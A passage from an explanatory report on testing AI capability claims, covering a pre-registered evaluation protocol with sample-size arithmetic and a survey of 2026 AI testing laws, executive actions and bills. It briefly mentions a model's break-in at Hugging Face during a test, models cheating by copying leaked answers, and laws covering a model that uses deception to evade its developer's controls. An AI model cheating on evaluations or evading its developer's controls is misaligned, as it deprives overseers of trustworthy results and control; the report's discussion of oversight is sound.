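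Before the test, both sides sign a document that states what counts as a payroll bug, what counts as solving one, how many attempts the model gets (one, in this case) and which scores would refute the claim. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores 74% can decide afterward that the hardest bugs weren't payroll bugs.

**Freeze the version.** The developer provides a hash of the weights and a list of the settings, filters and instructions it plans to release.

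To test the model on tasks it has not seen, the evaluator collects private bug reports from many companies, all filed after the model's training data ends, and picks tasks from them at random. Before the test, engineers check that each bug can be fixed from its description. If 5% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to solve 84% of the others to score 80%.

OpenAI's guidance calls for the strongest credible setup when the claim is about what a system can do. Since this claim is aimed at customers, they should also be able to buy the setup used in the test. The developer should state its token limit and price per task alongside the claim.

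**Run the test once.** The document says in advance which technical failures, such as a lost connection, allow a task to run again.

Reviewers read the transcripts to look for cheating and faulty tasks. A fix that the model copied from a leaked answer counts as a failure. If a task is faulty, the evaluator replaces it with the next one in a random order set in advance.

The evaluator publishes the score, whatever it is, by a date set in the contract, along with the setup and the number of earlier attempts at the test.

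How many bugs does this take? Suppose the evaluator wants to catch a model whose true success rate is 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a rate of exactly 80% by bad luck in either direction (a two-sided error of 5%), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the lower rate (a power of 80%). With $p_0 = 0.80$ for the claimed rate and $p_1 = 0.75$ for the lower one, the number of tasks is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 \approx 530$$

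The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 100 tasks, the evaluator would detect the 75% model only slightly more than one time in four. Telling 80% from 70% takes only about 140 tasks.

With 530 tasks, the document could set three outcomes:

| Tasks solved | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 405 or fewer | 76.4% or less | The claim fails, because a true rate of 80% would rarely give so low a score |
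| 406 to 417 | 76.6% to 78.7% | Undecided |
| 418 or more | 78.9% or more | The test supports a rate above 75%, so the claim is right or not far off |

The middle row is needed because failing to disprove a claim doesn't prove it. A model that really solves 80% of such bugs would land in the top row about 2% of the time and in the bottom row about 76% of the time. A model that solves 75% would land in the top row about 79% of the time and in the bottom row about 2%. To claim "at least 80%", a developer would need a higher score, 443 out of 530.

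The 530 tasks have to be independent. Ten bugs from the same company may involve the same confusing code, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the rest. If each company supplied ten bugs and the correlation between their results were 0.1, the evaluator would need 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 1,000.

The rule about earlier attempts prevents a developer from secretly repeating the test and publishing only a favorable result. A 75% model has about a 2% chance of reaching the bottom row in one test, but almost a 20% chance of reaching it at least once in ten tests, each with new tasks.

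### Objections to the protocol

Developers' first objection will be that a test like this would delay releases. At 45 minutes per task, the average for Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, 530 tasks take about 400 hours, or less than a day with 20 running at once. Checking for cheating takes longer, and METR allows at least one or two weeks for its evaluations. If the tasks were ready, the whole test could fit into 20 business days, but not into the single week that some evaluators get.

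A developer can release a model before testing the 80% claim about payroll bugs, as long as it leaves the claim out until the test is finished. A claim that a model is too weak to help build a weapon has to be tested before release, because the release itself could cause the harm. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that a capable misaligned model could do damage even earlier, during training or internal tests. Safety claims therefore need earlier testing, which is the best argument for assessing the training run.

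Cost is a more serious difficulty, and most of it would come from writing the tasks. Running 530 tasks would cost roughly \$3,600 to \$24,000 at Fable 5.2's cost per task on FrontierCode, depending on the effort setting. Writing them would take more than ten years of full-time work if each took as long as FrontierCode's tasks did. Using bugs that companies have already found and fixed would cost far less, though someone would still have to check them.

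Some tasks are too expensive to produce in such numbers. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models attack unpublished software flaws, which sell for \$50,000 to \$100,000 each. Buying 530 of them would cost \$26.5 million to \$53 million. An evaluator who can't afford that has to settle for a smaller test and a vaguer claim. High prices also make enclaves more attractive, because they let an evaluator reuse questions the developer has never seen.

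There may not be enough evaluators to test every claim. They could instead pick claims at random from a list that the developer submits before its announcement. If five of the 20 claims in a launch post are false, an evaluator who tests two has a 45% chance of picking at least one false claim. Because the developer wouldn't know which claims would be tested, even a few tests would encourage it to be careful about all of them.

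Shared rules would also save time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. For some tests, outsiders can check the company's methods instead of repeating the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this kind of review for worst-case experiments that needed equipment and skills few outsiders have. The reviewers pointed out gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI addressed them. A review like this is quicker than a new test, but it relies on results that the company produced.

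Better planning and more money can deal with most of these objections before release, but models that change afterward need continued testing. If the developer updates the payroll model in March, a result from January may no longer hold. The evaluator could test each major update on 140 new tasks, which would catch a fall from 80% to 70% about four times in five. Smaller declines would need larger tests or would show up only when scores fell across several updates. Retesting is also needed when someone builds a better harness for the same weights, because that could make a safety result out of date without any action by the developer.

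Some abilities can't show up in a short test. Even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices couldn't show how much more people might get out of a model after working with it for a year. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that short tests reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world, and that evaluation should continue while people use them. For payroll, a test before release could show only that the model's repairs worked on the day it made them. Checking a random sample of those repairs six months later could show whether they still worked and whether anyone had to redo them.

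## What laws and governments require

No American or European law requires a developer to test a claim the way the payroll one was tested before announcing it. Existing laws create four different duties: to publish documents, to make truthful claims, to let outsiders evaluate a model, and to get approval before releasing it. People often call all four "AI testing rules", although a company can fully meet the first duty by publishing a 300-page card of results that nobody can check.

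The table compares three of the main laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same developers |
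| What the developer must publish | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same |
| What must be truthful | Answers to the European Commission | Statements about catastrophic risk | Much the same |
| Outside evaluation | The Commission can order one | Optional, but the report must disclose it | Optional |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |
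| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Publishing documents

SB 53 comes closest to making system cards compulsory. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, stating the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework.

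SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests and doesn't require them to disclose token limits, the number of attempts or the results that would have changed their minds. It also leaves open to argument what counts as a new model. The law requires a report on each new or substantially modified model. Two months after it took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own card. If Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI can argue that it was neither new nor substantially modified.

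A company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), states have favored requiring documents over imposing liability partly because of the fight over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

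Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both states' definitions of such incidents mostly require actual harm, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore go unreported unless the deception clause applied.

In the EU, most of the paperwork goes to the regulator. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the EU's AI Office. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for the operations $C$ needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is

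$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but well outside the scope of California's law.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a report before each release, with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public gets a summary at most. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

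### When an unsupported claim breaks the law

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A claim about GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate has little to do with catastrophic risk, so older advertising and securities laws would have to cover it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser that cites tests must have tests that support the claim. A claim made without this support can be unlawful even if it later turns out to be true.

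The FTC applied the rule to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the company had built the model to classify academic writing, and independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than a coin toss. Workado settled without paying a fine but agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. Breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. The case centered on extending a test result to a wider domain, which is also the mistake a developer makes when it presents a GPQA score as proof of general reasoning.

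Courts usually treat a vague boast such as "the world's most intelligent model" as puffery, which does not create liability, because nobody can say precisely what would make it false. "49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0" and "fewer hallucinations than our last model" are objective claims, which can create liability if they are false. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer slogans, even though a careful reader would want the numbers.

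A company that sues a rival over an advertising claim in an American court generally has to show that the claim is false or misleading. If the advertisement cites tests, showing that the tests don't support the claim can be enough. EU consumer law goes further, because Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't supply it.

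Securities law protects investors from misleading claims about what a product can do. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty.

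The same rules apply to frontier developers, although neither company was one. The rules become stricter when a company sells shares to the public, because investors can sue it over a material misstatement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. A capability claim copied from a launch post into those documents therefore carries more legal risk than it did in the post.

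### Letting outsiders evaluate

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code promises to use qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer searched early but couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the source code.

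Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. What these audits can establish will depend on how much the auditors see, and an annual audit will come too late to affect most releases.

Customers can adopt their own testing requirements or agree to licenses that forbid testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a license forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency couldn't have accepted such a term for a high-impact system. April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to test these systems under realistic conditions before using them, have an independent reviewer within the agency examine the risk assessment, and keep monitoring the systems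 afterward. Because an agency tests the product for its own use, it can catch problems that a developer's general benchmark would miss. But this testing happens after the model's release and protects only that agency's work.

### Approval before release

Neither the EU nor any of the three American states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can, however, order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

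China comes much closer to a licensing system. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies have to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, at least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Most of the tested risks concern content, including political content, so passing provides little evidence about a model's hacking ability.

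In the United States, federal policy on approval changed several times in 2026, and part of it is secret.

### From CAISI to a secret framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

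Shortly after CAISI announced that it would test models, it had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). If CAISI couldn't freely announce the testing, outsiders had little reason to expect it to publish the results in full.

President Trump signed the order on June 2. It gave CAISI no role and instead assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of hacking ability. These tests would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". According to Campus Technology's *White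 House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or approval system.

Ten days later, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The directive relied on an export-control power never before used to control access to an AI model. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. A developer would surely consider that episode when deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

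The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its framework for evaluating AI models but would not publish it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

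### The lawsuit and the records

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism in American government, requested the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on September 1. The group accepted that the tests and thresholds could remain classified.

The first records arrived within about two weeks of the lawsuit, which is quick. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request in 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. But *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows the 132 pages almost entirely grayed out. They revealed little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

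On October 30 the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index of withheld records that the government had to provide.

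| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 pages | May 24 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 |

The messages in this list began five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was clearing companies' customers for early access before it had finished the written rules. Oddly, the record cited for the government's legal authority is a draft of the president's own order, though the index describes that draft as including discussion with government lawyers.

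The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, although an official had called it unclassified in August. The government may have classified some of it later, or the official may have been mistaken. A judge can settle this by reading the seven pages in private, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

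### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

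A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Members didn't discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One vice chair will build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems.

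*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies in the accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies choose them. Still, these public promises could indirectly have some legal force, because laws against deceptive claims would apply if a company falsely told customers or investors that an auditor had approved its controls.

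### Three bills in Congress

Federal bills on frontier AI became considerably stronger in the second half of 2026. In June, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act proposed to establish CAISI permanently in law. But DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

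The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The version introduced in July called for model cards, independent audits and incident reports, and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By December, Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the July bill, had proposed a revised version, and there were two other proposals. None of the three has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws.

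| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What they would test | Advanced models, for catastrophic risk | Advanced models, before release | Advanced models, before release and before use inside the company |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Safety standards set by the government |
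| Who could block a release | A new Commerce Department regulator | The same, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the government approves it, so a developer cannot release a model if its safety claim remains unproven. If the government instead has a power to block models, it has to act to stop a release, so a model can go on sale if its danger remains unproven. The SAFE AI Act combines such a power with standards that every model must meet. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which suggests they do not consider the present system fully voluntary.

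Only the SAFE AI Act would have models tested before a company uses them internally. This addresses the danger of a model causing harm before release, although it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Enforcing such a limit would require a reliable measure of improvement, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain even with inside information.

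The bill's worst weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months between June and November 2026.

### Compulsory or voluntary review

The arguments for voluntary review are speed and cooperation. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations that no law required, and developers gave it versions with weakened safeguards. Officials can change a voluntary test in a week, while Congress might need years to amend a statute. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and then freezing them won't work for a technology that changes this fast.

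A law could require developers to submit their models for testing without listing the tests, and let a regulator update the methods. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a process designed with the companies under review lacks independence. A developer can also leave a voluntary program just when its model most needs testing. Without a testing law, a government may resort to an improvised ban, as the June directive showed.

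In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI would only be effective if the agency could keep pace with every release. A small agency could delay releases or approve models without adequate testing. But because there are only about five frontier companies, the Institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Freedman prefers a competitive market of verifiers, but competition rewards leniency if developers choose their own verifiers.

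### Secrecy or public checking

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to stop just short of the threshold, and attackers could learn which weaknesses it considered most serious. If it published a list of trusted partners, thieves would know where to look for an unreleased model. The government also says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

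These reasons don't obviously justify keeping a seven-page description of the process secret. Protect Democracy argues that outside evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures like the Hugging Face break-in, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. Companies outside the program can't find out how to join. The government could publish the procedure, the legal basis and the number of models it has reviewed, while keeping the questions and the partners' names secret. Until it does, readers don't know what the review covered or whether a model could fail it, so "the government reviewed this model" is an unproven safety claim, much like a developer's own.

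### Do testing rules favor large developers?

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million and 4% at one that brings in $50 million. Large developers also have more influence over the rules.

California and New York reserve their strictest requirements for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act also set its requirements by size. Its cosponsor Scott Franklin said that it recognized "that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These rules would have little effect on a start-up that adapts another company's model for dentists.

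Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. As training becomes cheaper, a small developer may be able to build a dangerous model with far less than 10²⁶ operations. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

The charge of favoritism applies more to the secret framework than to the published laws. A start-up can read SB 53 and work out whether the law covers it, but it can't read the framework, whose terms the government has shared with selected companies. It also can't tell whether a competitor became a trusted partner and got a new model weeks earlier.
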